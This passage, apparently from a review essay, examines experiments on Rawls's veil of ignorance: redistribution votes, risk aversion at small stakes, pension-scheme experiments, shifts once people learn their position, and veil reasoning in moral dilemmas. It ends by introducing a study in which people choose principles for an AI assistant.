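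Another possible reason for the difference is that spectators consider how the recipients will feel. Charité and colleagues (2022) found that people redistributed less between two strangers when the strangers knew what they had originally received. If a person who knows they have 90 points feels a tax as a loss, a considerate spectator may hesitate to tax them. This would change what the spectator wants for other people without changing their view of who deserves the money. The finding also suggests that hiding recipients' original payoffs from them can affect the decisions of a spectator who has no position in the distribution.

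Stakeholders who knew their relative position, by contrast, voted mainly in their own interest. The veil made stakeholders' votes less selfish, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk and people's guesses about their own scores. Since redistribution did not reduce the total, any cautious stakeholder who thought they were equally likely to have scored higher or lower should have voted for 100 per cent, whatever they believed about merit. A high vote behind the veil may therefore reflect only a wish for insurance, so the spectators' votes are better evidence of what people think is fair.

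But spectators are also more likely to be swayed by guesses about what the experimenter wants, because acting on those guesses costs them nothing. Someone who votes for a moderate rate in every round may simply want to look reasonable. The Venice spectators were also not complete outsiders, since members of each group changed roles from round to round. In the version where everyone knew the test results, spectators who had more often been the better scorer voted for more redistribution when luck had put the better scorer behind. They seem to have sided with the person whose position they had usually held.

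## The size of payoffs and the risk of a bad outcome

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how people would make a choice that determined their whole lives, whereas laboratory participants usually choose how to divide small sums of money. People have good reason to protect themselves against a lifetime of poverty, but much less reason to avoid going home with €2 instead of €8.

### Caution over small sums

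Expected-utility theory implies that people should be almost neutral to risk when the sums are small compared with what they own. In Hörisch's Mannheim lottery, a student who transferred 3 of the 12 points turned an even chance of €12 or nothing into an even chance of €9 or €1.50, which lowered the expected payoff by 75 cents. If the student considered only the money in the experiment, this choice implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 0.4, which is mild.

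If the student instead had €1,000 to live on and thought of the payoff as an addition to it, the same transfer would imply a coefficient of about 93. Someone that cautious would refuse a coin flip that risked a €10 loss, however large the prize for winning. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result in 2000. With the same €1,000 and a coefficient of 3, which is typical of the answers to questionnaires about imagined societies, the student should transfer nothing.

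Most Mannheim students did transfer something, so they were not choosing in this way. They may have treated the experiment as separate from the rest of their money, or disliked the idea of leaving with nothing. In the group experiments, students may also have been thinking about real families.

A coefficient estimated from small payoffs is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would choose when their whole life was at stake. This weakens the evidence both for and against Rawls. A student who maximises the average payoff when choosing over a few euros might be very cautious about a lifetime's income.

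### Lower floors and a $40 credit

Frohlich and Oppenheimer accepted that wording could not turn their payoffs into lifetime wages, but it could make the stakes feel larger. They reasoned that if this changed people's choices, the small payoffs were probably a poor test of the theories.

In one version, the researchers changed the menus for the individual rounds so that the lowest incomes were lower and the highest ones higher. They expected what they called "nastier" floors to draw attention to the worst outcome and make the maximin rule more attractive. In another version, they wrote a $40 credit on each student's payoff sheet before the group discussion, and the group's rule would then determine how much of it each student lost. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, so the researchers again expected more support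 for maximin. Some groups had both changes.

The table compares these groups with the 15 North American groups that used the standard version. All of them drew their incomes at random.

| Version | Floor constraint | Average-maximising rule | Range constraint | Maximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wider spread | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Losses from $40 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread and losses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

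None of the 30 groups with a changed version chose the maximin rule. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, as six of the 22 groups that divided losses chose the average-maximising rule, compared with one of the 23 that divided gains. If the framing made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often take more risks when every option involves a loss, which could explain the result. However, the researchers ran different versions at different universities, so some of the difference may come from the students.

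The changes did not raise the floors either. The next table compares groups at the same university, with the number of groups in brackets.

| University | Average floor | Average floor after the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | Standard: $10,357 (7) | Losses: $10,167 (6) | 0.914 |
| Maryland | Standard: $12,125 (4) | Wider spread: $9,770 (6) | 0.171 |
| Florida State | Losses: $10,667 (3) | Losses and wider spread: $10,000 (4) | 0.653 |

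With so few groups, these comparisons could have missed large effects. In Maryland, the true effect of the wider spread could plausibly range from a fall of about $6,000 to a rise of about $1,300. Any fall may have occurred because students who had just seen menus with very low incomes took them as a guide to a reasonable minimum.

The bigger weakness is that neither change raised the amount of money at stake in the group decision. The wider spread applied only to the individual rounds, where students earned very little. The loss version offered the same payoffs as the others and changed only their description. The results therefore show that people still chose a floor after some reframing, but not what they would choose if they had a lot to lose.

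The money seems to have mattered little to many of the students. When asked whether the expected payment was enough to affect their choices, the North Americans averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the Polish students averaged 2.2. Those who agreed more tended to rank the average-maximising rule slightly higher at the start (correlation 0.09). If real money made people think like Rawls's parties, they should have ranked that rule lower.

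### Real money and imagined money

Typical answers to the unpaid grandchild questionnaires imply more caution than the paid choices behind the veil in Xiamen, with a coefficient of 2 to 3 compared with about 1.2. People may exaggerate their caution when no money is at stake, or they may be more cautious about a lifetime's income than about a payment of around $9. The two kinds of study also differ in their participants and wording, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of payment from the effect of the size of the payoffs.

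In an experiment on private gambles, Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) offered people a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. People became much more cautious when the researchers actually paid the larger prizes, but multiplying imaginary prizes made little difference.

If people react in the same way behind a veil, unpaid questionnaires will understate how cautious they would be with large sums. Tausch and colleagues worried about the opposite bias, that people exaggerate their support for the needy when generosity is free. Both biases could be present, and researchers could measure them by giving the same veil task to several groups, paying only some of them, and varying the size of the payoffs in both the paid and unpaid groups.

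Researchers could also raise the stakes cheaply by running the experiment where a few dollars are a large part of a day's income. Most paid veil experiments have used university students instead. Koch and colleagues studied rural households in Thailand, but asked people to choose between a joint draw and separate draws, which does not test whether poorer people want a higher minimum payoff.

### Tripling the payoffs in a pension scheme

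One veil experiment did multiply real payoffs, although its main subject was pensions. Richer people tend to live longer and so collect their pensions for longer. Most rich countries have reduced redistribution from high pensions to low ones since about 1980, although one might expect them to increase it to make up for this difference. Krieger, Meemann and Traub (2022), in *Inequality, Life Expectancy, and the Intragenerational Redistribution Puzzle*, tested whether the difference in life expectancy itself makes people less willing to redistribute.

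They recruited 250 people at the University of Hamburg's laboratory. Each person saw five positions with different pension entitlements, such as 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 points, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to choose how much to redistribute. The pension for a position was

pension = r × [(1 − λ) × own entitlement + λ × average entitlement],

where λ is the slider setting and r, the replacement ratio, converts entitlements into pensions. At 0 per cent, pensions were proportional to entitlements, and at 100 per cent they were all equal. Participants learned their position only at the end, when the middle choice in their group of five determined the payoffs in one randomly chosen round.

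Half the rounds used r = 0.1 and the other half used r = 0.3, which made every pension three times as large. Participants chose an average of 66.2 per cent redistribution with the smaller pensions and 61.9 per cent with the larger ones. If larger payoffs made people more cautious, one would expect an increase instead of this small decrease. But average earnings for the whole session were only €18, and participants may have thought of r as the size of a welfare state, not just as a multiplier of their own pay.

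### When the poor are likelier to get nothing

The researchers represented early death by a chance of losing the whole pension. Different participants faced different risks.

| Chance of receiving nothing | Average redistribution chosen |
|---|---|
| No risk | 70.2% |
| 20% in every position | 67.9% |
| From 33% in the lowest position to 7% in the highest | 53.6% |
| The same unequal risks, with compensation | 60.6% |

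An equal risk of a bad outcome made no significant difference. When the poor faced a higher risk, participants redistributed less, although a fair-minded person might redistribute more to make up for it.

Part of the reason is that redistribution now lowered the average expected payoff. A point moved to a poor position was more likely to be lost, because the person in that position was less likely to collect it. With the entitlements above and an r of 0.3, the average falls from 500 points with no redistribution to 480 with equal pensions.

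This loss is enough to make a purely self-interested person redistribute less behind the veil. When everyone faces the same risk, equalising pensions doesn't change their average, so anyone who dislikes risk should set the slider to 100 per cent. When risks are unequal, the best setting is about 35 per cent for someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5, 67 per cent for a coefficient of 1 and 83 per cent for a coefficient of 2. The fall from 67.9 to 53.6 per cent therefore need not reflect any change in how people felt about the poor.

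To remove this explanation, the researchers added enough points to every pension for participants in the last row of the table to make up for the expected loss, so a cautious and self-interested person should again have chosen equal pensions. Average redistribution rose, but stayed about 7 percentage points below its level under equal risk. Krieger and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to an "alienation effect", meaning that people give less weight to the poor when the poor are also likely to die early.

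The evidence for this effect is not strong. The tests that found clear differences treated each participant's six choices as independent. A regression that allowed for repeated choices found no significant difference between the unequal-risk versions with and without compensation. Judging by its standard errors, the difference between compensated and equal risk was borderline significant. The researchers also reported that the effect came from people who would normally redistribute most, such as those who dislike inequality or think success is mostly luck. But the relationship between these attitudes and redistribution did not differ significantly between the two versions, so chance could explain this pattern too.

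The researchers then changed the experiment so that people had to work for their pensions. The registered plan, which shares its title with the working paper, *Inequality, Life Expectancy, and the Intragenerational Redistribution Puzzle* (Krieger, Meemann and Traub, 2023), first tied higher entitlements to longer waiting times, and later replaced the waiting with a task of positioning sliders on a screen. A random draw still assigned the positions, and participants knew before choosing that they would have to do the work attached to the position they drew.

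*Inequality, life expectancy, and the alienation effect* (Krieger, Meeman and Traub, 2025) reports a version with work, in which unequal risk again reduced support for redistribution when redistribution lost money. *Life Expectancy, Intragenerational Redistribution, and the Alienation Effect* (Meemann, Rikker and Traub, 2026) explains that the effect in the 2025 experiment was due to this loss and was correlated with people's beliefs about justice. The name "alienation" is somewhat misleading, because a cautious person with no feelings about the poor would also redistribute less when the money is likely to be wasted. However, the correlation suggests that self-interest was not the whole explanation.

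The 2026 study is a registered follow-up in which half of the planned 120 participants know their position before they choose. Meemann and colleagues expect unequal risk to reduce redistribution by the same amount with and without the veil. They planned 30 participants for each of the four combinations of veil and risk, slightly more than the 26 they calculated they needed to detect an effect as large as the one in 2025. Reliably detecting that the veil had doubled or removed the effect would take about 52 per combination, because comparing two effects takes more data than detecting one. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the veil does not change the effect.

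Of the pension versions, only the one with no risk gives a maximin chooser a reason to redistribute. Each increase in redistribution raised the lowest pension in that version, so a maximin chooser would pick equal pensions. The average choice of 70.2 per cent fell well short of that. Equal pensions were also best for any self-interested person who disliked risk, so this version cannot distinguish maximin from ordinary risk aversion. In the versions with a risk of losing the pension, the worst possible payoff is zero, and redistribution changes neither that payoff nor the overall chance of getting it. A maximin chooser therefore has no reason to prefer one slider setting to another.

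### Insurance against disaster

R. M. Hare thought that Rawls's case for maximin was really a case for insuring against calamity. He argued that in a society rich enough to give everyone an acceptable life, someone insuring against calamity would accept a small loss for the least advantaged in return for a very large gain for others, which maximin forbids.

Whether the two approaches differ depends on how close the lowest income is to disaster. In the booklet's sample menu, distribution 3 has a lowest income of $14,000 and distribution 4 has a lowest income of $15,000. If the classes are equal in size, their average incomes are $21,200 and $18,200. Suppose a family needs a certain income to survive, and the chooser is moderately cautious about income above that level (with a coefficient of 1 on the surplus).

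If survival costs less than about $13,800, the chooser prefers distribution 3, even though the poorest family may have only a few hundred dollars to spare. Above that figure they prefer distribution 4, and if survival costs more than $14,000, only distribution 4 keeps everyone alive. A person who is only insuring against disaster will therefore make the maximin choice when the other distributions leave the poorest with barely enough to survive, or less. They are still maximising expected utility, as Harsanyi recommended.

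Rawls would reply that his parties care little for gains above a secure minimum, so they have no reason to lower that minimum for a higher average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups seemed to care about such gains. The typical floor chosen by the North American groups was close to the $10,000 the researchers used as a poverty line, and most groups set no ceiling on incomes. This fits Hare's account better than Rawls's, at least as a description of the society the students had in mind.

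These experiments are much weaker evidence about how people act when they face disaster themselves. No student risked hunger, and the low incomes on the standard menus paid around a dollar. On Hare's account, groups should set their floor by what a family needs, so widening the spread of incomes should leave the floor roughly unchanged. The results are consistent with that account, but also with students ignoring the money and giving their opinions about welfare.

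A better test would offer a choice in which even the lowest incomes are safely above the disaster level. In one of the paid menus in the group experiments, the maximin distribution has a lowest income of $14,000 and an average of $22,700, while another has a lowest income of $12,000 and an average of $24,500. Both minimums are above the poverty line, so someone insuring against poverty should choose the second distribution and a maximin chooser the first. Researchers could then lower the second distribution's minimum to $8,000 and see whether the people who chose it switch to the first.

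For the risk to be real, participants would also need something to lose besides a small payment. The Taiwanese experiment by Teng and colleagues came closest to this, because a student who received too few tokens lost a useful tool for the later task.

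## What changes when people learn their position

A rule that people choose behind the veil may lose their support once they know who pays for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people have a right to what they earn, and that any rule requiring a particular pattern of incomes violates that right. Frohlich and Oppenheimer based the alienation hypothesis on this argument, predicting that people will become less satisfied with an impartially chosen rule as they experience redistribution.

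If people change their minds, the cause could be self-interest, a sense that income was earned, or new beliefs about their prospects. Self-interest would make low earners want more redistribution and high earners less, whether the money came from work or luck. A sense that income was earned should matter mainly when people have worked for it, and should lead low earners who think others did more to ask for less redistribution. New beliefs can change choices even while positions are uncertain, because someone who expects to do well has less need for redistribution as insurance.

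### Three rounds of paid work

The 18 Maryland groups that worked for their pay after choosing a rule, five of them by majority vote, corrected spelling mistakes in three rounds. Ten other groups, on which Frohlich and Oppenheimer had imposed an income floor, did the same task. After each round, the researchers converted every student's earnings into a yearly income. Where a floor applied, they taxed students above it in proportion to their earnings and used the money to bring the others up to it.

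Support for the floor barely changed. Of 105 students who worked under a floor constraint, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 afterwards. Average satisfaction with the rule, on a five-point scale, was 3.80 before the first round and 3.85 after the last. Students who paid more in taxes than they received ended at 4.00, and those who received more than they paid ended at 3.71. The net payers were already more satisfied before anyone had earned or paid anything.

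Students who chose their rule unanimously became more confident in their rankings during the work (from 3.84 to 4.26). Confidence did not change among those who decided by majority, and it barely changed among those with an imposed rule. Students who had chosen their rule were also more satisfied with it at first than those with an imposed rule (3.94 versus 3.33). This gap had halved by the end, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that students with an imposed floor had come to like it. But only 15 of those students had rated their satisfaction before the work, compared with 42 at the end, so the average may have risen only because more people answered.

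The effect on output was larger. The table gives the average number of mistakes that each student corrected.

| Students | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients, chosen rule | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients, imposed rule | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxpayers, chosen rule | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers, imposed rule | 7.52 | 8.17 |

Recipients who had chosen their rule corrected almost 50 per cent more mistakes in the last round than in the first, even though many students had feared in discussion that a guaranteed income would make people lazy. They also corrected 77 per cent more than recipients under an imposed rule (p = 0.002). Taxpayers did about equally well under chosen and imposed rules.

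The groups that chose their rule had also talked for longer, so friendship might explain the difference. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that friendship should have raised output immediately, and it did not. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because recipients found out only after the first round that the others were paying for them, and a student who had got to know the group might have felt obliged to work harder from then on.

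Students who personally preferred the rule they worked under also improved, from 5.4 corrections to 6.9, while those who preferred another rule went from 5.2 to 5.0. Agreeing with the rule may not have caused the difference, since cooperative students may both accept the group's rule and try harder. Every group worked under a floor or a range constraint, so the experiment cannot show how much students would have produced if they had kept all their earnings.

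A group of five may accept redistribution more easily than a whole country would. One of the groups that worked for its pay agreed to split everything equally because its members thought they could trust one another. A member who supported the split said that with fifty million people, "there's no way I'd agree to it".

The more serious limitation is that students could not replace the rule and could only report their opinions, which did not affect their earnings. A student who resented the tax might still have rated the floor highly out of loyalty to a decision they had helped to make.

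### A second vote

In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) divided 34 students at the University of Freiburg into three groups. Each group chose by majority vote among four income schemes, ranging from very unequal to equal pay for all. The students then solved multiplication problems or searched for words in a puzzle, and their rank determined their income under the chosen scheme. They voted again before a second round of work, but this time 80 per cent of each person's income carried over from the first round and only 20 per cent depended on the new result. The researchers wanted to represent a society in which people largely inherit their incomes.

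All three groups chose the equal scheme first and, once students knew how well they had done, the most unequal scheme second. This switch need not mean that they had lost faith in equality. Because of the carry-over, the first scheme determined 90 per cent of a student's total pay and the second only 10 per cent. The groups had in effect secured a high common income and then competed for a small bonus. Wolf and Lenger think the students treated the two votes as a package, which makes the outcome similar to a floor constraint.

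The students' motives are harder to identify. Those who voted for the unequal scheme in the second round had scored higher in the first, as self-interest would predict, but the difference was not significant. One law student said in an interview that it was fine to be cautious before knowing how good you were, and then to want more money for doing more. This answer gives two reasons, new information about ability and having earned the money. Incomes carried over for every participant, so the experiment also cannot show whether the carry-over caused the switch.

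### Proposals before and after the results

A cleaner comparison comes from Bjerk (2016), in *In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance*. In each of six rounds, 86 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions on subjects such as mathematics, sport and vocabulary. The pay for a correct answer was random and differed from person to person. Each student proposed a number p between 0 and 1, and the computer applied one randomly chosen proposal to everyone:

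payoff = (1 − p) × own earnings + p × average earnings.

In half the sessions, students made the proposal before they knew the type of question or their rate of pay. In the others, they made it after seeing their own earnings and everyone else's. Each student took part in only one version, so nobody felt bound by an earlier answer.

| Proposal | Earnings unknown | Earnings known |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | under 15% | almost 35% |
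| Something in between | over 75% | about 30% |
| Complete redistribution | under 10% | just over 30% |

Students' proposals became more extreme once they knew their earnings. Over 70 per cent of those who had earned more than the average proposed no redistribution, and almost 60 per cent of those who had earned less proposed complete redistribution. The average proposal hardly changed, from 0.4 before students knew their earnings to 0.5 afterwards. A group's average can therefore stay stable while agreement within the group breaks down, which matters for a theory like Rawls's that depends on everyone accepting the same principle.

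Bjerk concluded that most people wanted redistribution behind the veil as insurance. The choices in front of the veil support the idea that people were self-interested, but insurance does not fully explain the choices behind it. Redistribution did not reduce the total, so a student who disliked risk and expected average earnings should have proposed complete redistribution. Fewer than one in ten did, and the median proposal was 0.35. Many students may have expected to do better than average, enjoyed the gamble, or thought that good performers should keep some of their advantage.

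About 30 per cent of proposals with earnings known were neither 0 nor 1, which self-interest cannot explain. Most of these came from students with earnings close to the average, for whom a moderate proposal cost very little. Sex, political views and stated willingness to gamble did not predict who made them. A few students gave up much more, with 6 per cent of proposals from above-average earners being for complete redistribution.

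Conversation made high earners more generous. In another version, 40 students saw their earnings and then chatted anonymously for five minutes before making their proposals. The share proposing no redistribution fell to about 15 per cent, and the share proposing exactly 0.5 rose from about 5 to over 25 per cent. Low earners did not make similar concessions, as the share asking for complete redistribution stayed just over 30 per cent. Bjerk did not save the messages, so it is unclear whether the high earners responded to arguments, to pleas or just to hearing from the people who would lose.

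Bjerk also looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, where people learn their position gradually. Americans in a long-running survey moved up or down the income distribution by an average of 19 percentiles between the ages of 23 and 25, but by only 10 between 45 and 47. In a separate survey, 16 per cent of people aged 60 to 65 expressed the strongest possible opposition to government redistribution, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 20 to 25. The strongest support was also more common in the older group, at 22 per cent compared with 17 per cent. Opinions may harden with age for reasons unrelated to income, so these surveys only loosely support the laboratory result.

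### Did people think they had earned the money?

High earners who refuse to share may believe that they deserve their income. To test this, Bjerk gave 35 more students entirely random earnings, with no questions to answer. Their proposals were just as extreme as those of students who had answered questions, and the two sets of proposals did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). People evidently do not need to have worked for money to want to keep it. But the test cannot rule out that students in the original version felt they deserved their earnings, because luck had already set their pay per answer and the contrast between earned and unearned money was therefore weak.

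*Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik 2006) reports an experiment in Kraków that tied pay closely to work and first asked students what they considered fair. The students imagined dividing 105 złoty among three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets of text. Of the 72 who went on to the main experiment, 42 (58 per cent) chose 15, 30 and 60, which pays everyone the same per sheet. Each student then opened an envelope containing one, two or four sheets, decoded them, and earned 15 złoty per sheet.

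The students next played a game in pairs, in which one player earned more than the other. In every round, each player voted for a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and the average of the two votes applied to both incomes. Either 10 or 30 per cent of the revenue was lost, and the players split the rest equally. High earners gain from a vote of 0 and low earners from a vote of 100, so selfish players would end up with a rate of 50 per cent. The table shows the effect of a 50 per cent rate in złoty and the low earners' actual average votes.

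| Earnings of the pair | Revenue lost | Low earner's gain | High earner's loss | Low earner's average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 15 | 10% | 2.63 | 4.88 | 57% |
| 30 and 15 | 30% | 0.38 | 7.13 | 41% |
| 60 and 30 | 10% | 5.25 | 9.75 | 59% |
| 60 and 30 | 30% | 0.75 | 14.25 | 54% |
| 60 and 15 | 10% | 9.38 | 13.13 | 79% |
| 60 and 15 | 30% | 5.63 | 16.88 | 75% |

High earners voted for an average tax of 1 to 5 per cent, but their motives are unclear because a low tax both served their interests and matched the equal pay per sheet that most students had called fair. In 29 of the first 35 games, the pair had enough money to give both players what the low earner had earlier called fair. In 23 of these (79 per cent), the low earner still pushed the high earner below that amount. If the belief that people deserve pay in proportion to their work had governed these votes, low earners would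 not have cut the high earners' pay.

Self-interest explains most of this, but not all. In the fourth row of the table, low earners voted for a 54 per cent tax that could bring them less than one złoty and cost their partners more than fourteen. Some may have been envious. Others may have wanted to pressure the high earners, who could make voluntary gifts after the tax. A gift in exchange for a low vote would have left both players better off.

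Some students who voted for a high tax may not have abandoned a principle. The fairness question was hypothetical and gave no reason why one person had decoded more sheets than another. By the time they voted, students knew that an envelope had determined how many sheets each person received. A student who had received a single sheet could reasonably think that the others had been lucky to get more work, and that proportional pay was therefore less fair than it had seemed.

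### Half-lifted veils

People often know something about their prospects without knowing where they will end up. In the partial version of Gerber and colleagues' Hamburg experiment, participants chose a community knowing only that their productivity was one of two values. The table shows, by what participants had learned, the choices of this group and of those who knew their exact productivity.

| Own productivity | Keep own income | Share by investment | Share equally |
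|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or 3 | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| 1.2 or 5 | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| 3 or 5 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Certainly 1.2 | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Certainly 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Certainly 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Most participants lost interest in sharing after learning only that they did not have the lowest productivity. Participants with this information behaved almost like those who knew that their productivity was 3 or 5.

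Redistribution is especially fragile when people choose a community by moving to it. A tax vote binds everyone, but in this experiment productive people could leave, and the rest could share only with one another. When everyone knew their productivity, a third of choices were for a sharing community, but only 11 per cent led to any redistribution. The share that did was 43 per cent when people had partial knowledge of their productivity and 59 per cent when they had none.

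At the end, the researchers asked participants which rule they would impose on their whole group if they could. Of those who had chosen without knowing their productivity, 13 per cent would have let everyone keep their own income, although 35 per cent of their actual choices had been for that rule. Some of them probably wanted a society that shared but doubted that enough others would join it. By contrast, 95 per cent of participants who imagined knowing that their productivity was 5 would have imposed the rule that suited them. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate the wish to share.

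The biased expectations that Gerber and colleagues found behind the full veil also affected choices behind the partial one. People whose previous productivity was 5 were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose sharing by investment than people whose previous productivity was 1.2, other things being equal. The researchers think that people who have just done well expect their productivity to fall and want protection, while those who have just done badly expect it to rise.

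Mistaken expectations cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect was even larger, at 31 points, among participants who already knew their productivity exactly. They may have been reacting to the loss itself, since a productivity of 1.2 feels worse after a productivity of 5 than after another 1.2.

### Tax votes with nobody else in the group

It is easier to isolate beliefs about prospects if participants have no other people to care about. Konrad and Morath (2010), in *Social Mobility and Redistributive Taxation*, arranged this by placing each of 96 participants in Munich in a group with two simulated players. The participants knew that a computer controlled the other two and that it maximised their payoffs. The three members of a group had wages of 0, 3 and 6. In each of 12 rounds they voted on a tax rate, usually with the middle vote deciding, and then chose how hard to work:

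payoff = (1 − tax rate) × wage × effort − ½ × effort² + half the taxes paid by the other two.

The best effort is (1 − tax rate) × wage, so taxes discourage work. With no tax, the three players earn 0, 4.5 and 18, an average of 7.5. With a tax of 50 per cent, each earns about 5.6. A maximin chooser would vote for 50 per cent, and someone who wants the highest average would vote for zero. Players who know their wage and want the most for themselves should vote for 50 per cent if their wage is 0, 33 per cent if it is 3, and zero if it is 6.

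Different participants faced different degrees of mobility. The table gives their average votes in the last six rounds, when they had some experience.

| Wage at the time of the vote | Same wage in every round | New wage each round | 75% chance of a new draw after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | 67.4% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 32.8% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 23.6% |

Participants with a permanent wage of 3 voted almost exactly as self-interest predicts. When the computer drew a new wage each round, middle earners voted for a tax about 12 points lower. Their material interest was the same in both versions, because they knew their wage for the current round and the vote applied only to that round. Generosity and a sense of desert relative to others cannot explain the change, because participants had nobody to be fair to and nobody whose work they could compare with their own.

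Konrad and Morath suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that low taxes are better when incomes are likely to change. That would make sense in ordinary life, where tax rates often outlast a person's current job. On this account, beliefs about prospects best explain the middle earners' votes, but they found no further effect of whether a participant's wage had just risen or fallen. This differs from the Hamburg result and suggests that expecting change can matter even when the most recent change does not.

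The last 24 participants voted behind the veil, knowing that they would have one of the three wages but not which. Their average vote in the last six rounds was 22.7 per cent. Over all the rounds, ten averaged less than 10 per cent, close to what would maximise their expected payoff. Another 13 averaged between 20 and 40 per cent, with a mean of 28.5, and one averaged 60. Konrad and Morath think the middle group may have mistakenly averaged the rates they would want at each of the three wages (50, 33 and 0), which gives about 28.

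Risk aversion explains these votes equally well. Before learning their wage, a self-interested person with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, who considered only the payoff from the current round, would choose a tax of 28.4 per cent. After learning it, they would vote for 50, 33 or 0 per cent, depending on the wage. Only their information would have changed, so a fall from 28.4 per cent to zero would not show that a high wage had made them selfish.

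## Using the veil to change a later judgement

In some experiments, participants first imagine not knowing who they will be, or choose a rule before learning their position. Researchers then measure what the participants judge, endorse or do once they have all the facts, and usually compare them with people who never went behind the veil. Any impartiality the exercise produces may not last, because many people in the paid experiments followed their own interests as soon as they learned their position.

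### Saving the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 people and registered their plans for four in advance. One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Most people think that pushing is wrong.

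Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want purely for themselves. They would have a five-in-six chance of living if the decision-maker pushed and a one-in-six chance otherwise. They then read the ordinary dilemma and judged whether pushing was acceptable. The control group read only the ordinary dilemma.

The table shows the odds behind the veil in this dilemma and three others. The details of the hospital case come from The Ladders, a careers news site, and those of the donation from Brancaccio and Shin (2020), in *Want to be fair?*

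| Dilemma | Option with the larger total benefit | Chance of benefiting under that option | Chance under the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push one person to save five | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Hospital oxygen | Take one patient off oxygen to save nine | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Self-driving car | Hit a wall, killing the passenger, to spare nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Donation of $200 | Cure two people in India, not one in the United States | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

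In all four cases, people who had done the veil-of-ignorance exercise were more likely to favour the larger total afterwards. The donation involved real money, so the effect extended beyond stated opinions.

The exercise also makes people think about numbers and imagine being someone else, either of which might change their answers. To control for this, a version of the car dilemma with 735 people gave the comparison group an exercise with the odds reversed, in which they imagined having nine chances in ten of being the passenger. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers. However, people in the comparison group who had just said they wanted the car to protect the passenger may have stuck to that answer for consistency, which would widen the gap between the groups. Huang and colleagues ran further controls and concluded that neither anchoring on the first answer, nor reasoning about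 probabilities, nor taking another perspective could explain the effects.

The veil exercise matters most when the larger total conflicts with some other moral rule. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal care, respondents made their choice without a veil, and an overwhelming majority sent a lifeboat to five people instead of one. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a one-in-two chance of rescue with the coin toss and a five-in-six chance if the boat went to the larger group. In the footbridge case the numbers are the same, but saving the five means killing the sixth person.

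People can stand by what they said behind the veil and still object to pushing. Wanting a stranger to push when you would probably be among the five is a preference about your own survival. It settles whether anyone may use a person's body to stop a trolley only if you already think that impartial self-interest determines what is right. Rawls did not apply the veil to individual cases of this kind.

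### Who gets the last ventilator?

A 2021 follow-up by Huang's team used a dilemma that had become real during the first peak of Covid-19. A hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old arrives moments before a 25-year-old. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other will die. American participants judged whether the doctor could give it to the younger patient, which would save 55 years of life instead of 15 but break the rule of first come, first served.

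The veil group first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. The table gives the percentage who favoured the younger patient, leaving out people who failed a comprehension check.

| Experiment | Participants | Control group's judgement | Veil group's answer for themselves | Veil group's later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 414 | 53 | 73 | 66 |
| Second | 1,256 | 53 | 77 | 61 |

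The later judgement moved by 13 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second. More people failed the checks in the veil group, which could have distorted the comparison, but the effect was similar with everyone included.

In the larger experiment, the control group's judgements depended on age. Only 33 per cent of those aged 60 or over thought it acceptable to favour the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of people that age who had done the exercise. The researchers' estimates imply that the exercise made little difference to people aged 30 or under (roughly 65 per cent without it and 61 per cent with it), so the shift came from people over 30. One would expect this pattern if the exercise removed a bias towards one's own age group. Only 110 participants were aged 60 or over, so the size of the change in that group is uncertain.

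About a quarter of the veil group wanted the older patient to have the ventilator, although they were told to consider only themselves. This choice is hard to explain by self-interest, because first come, first served gives an even chance of dying at 25 or at 80, while the alternative gives an even chance of dying at 65 or at 80. Some people probably chose what they thought was fair, or could not set aside their actual age.

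### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues wanted a fair way to decide which principles should govern AI. The team, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Participants harvested trees for a bonus in groups of four. The four fields held different numbers of trees and were assigned at random. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. One principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", sent the assistant to the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they describe it as maximising the lowest outcome, which makes it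 a version of the maximin rule. The veil group chose before learning their field, and the control group chose afterwards.

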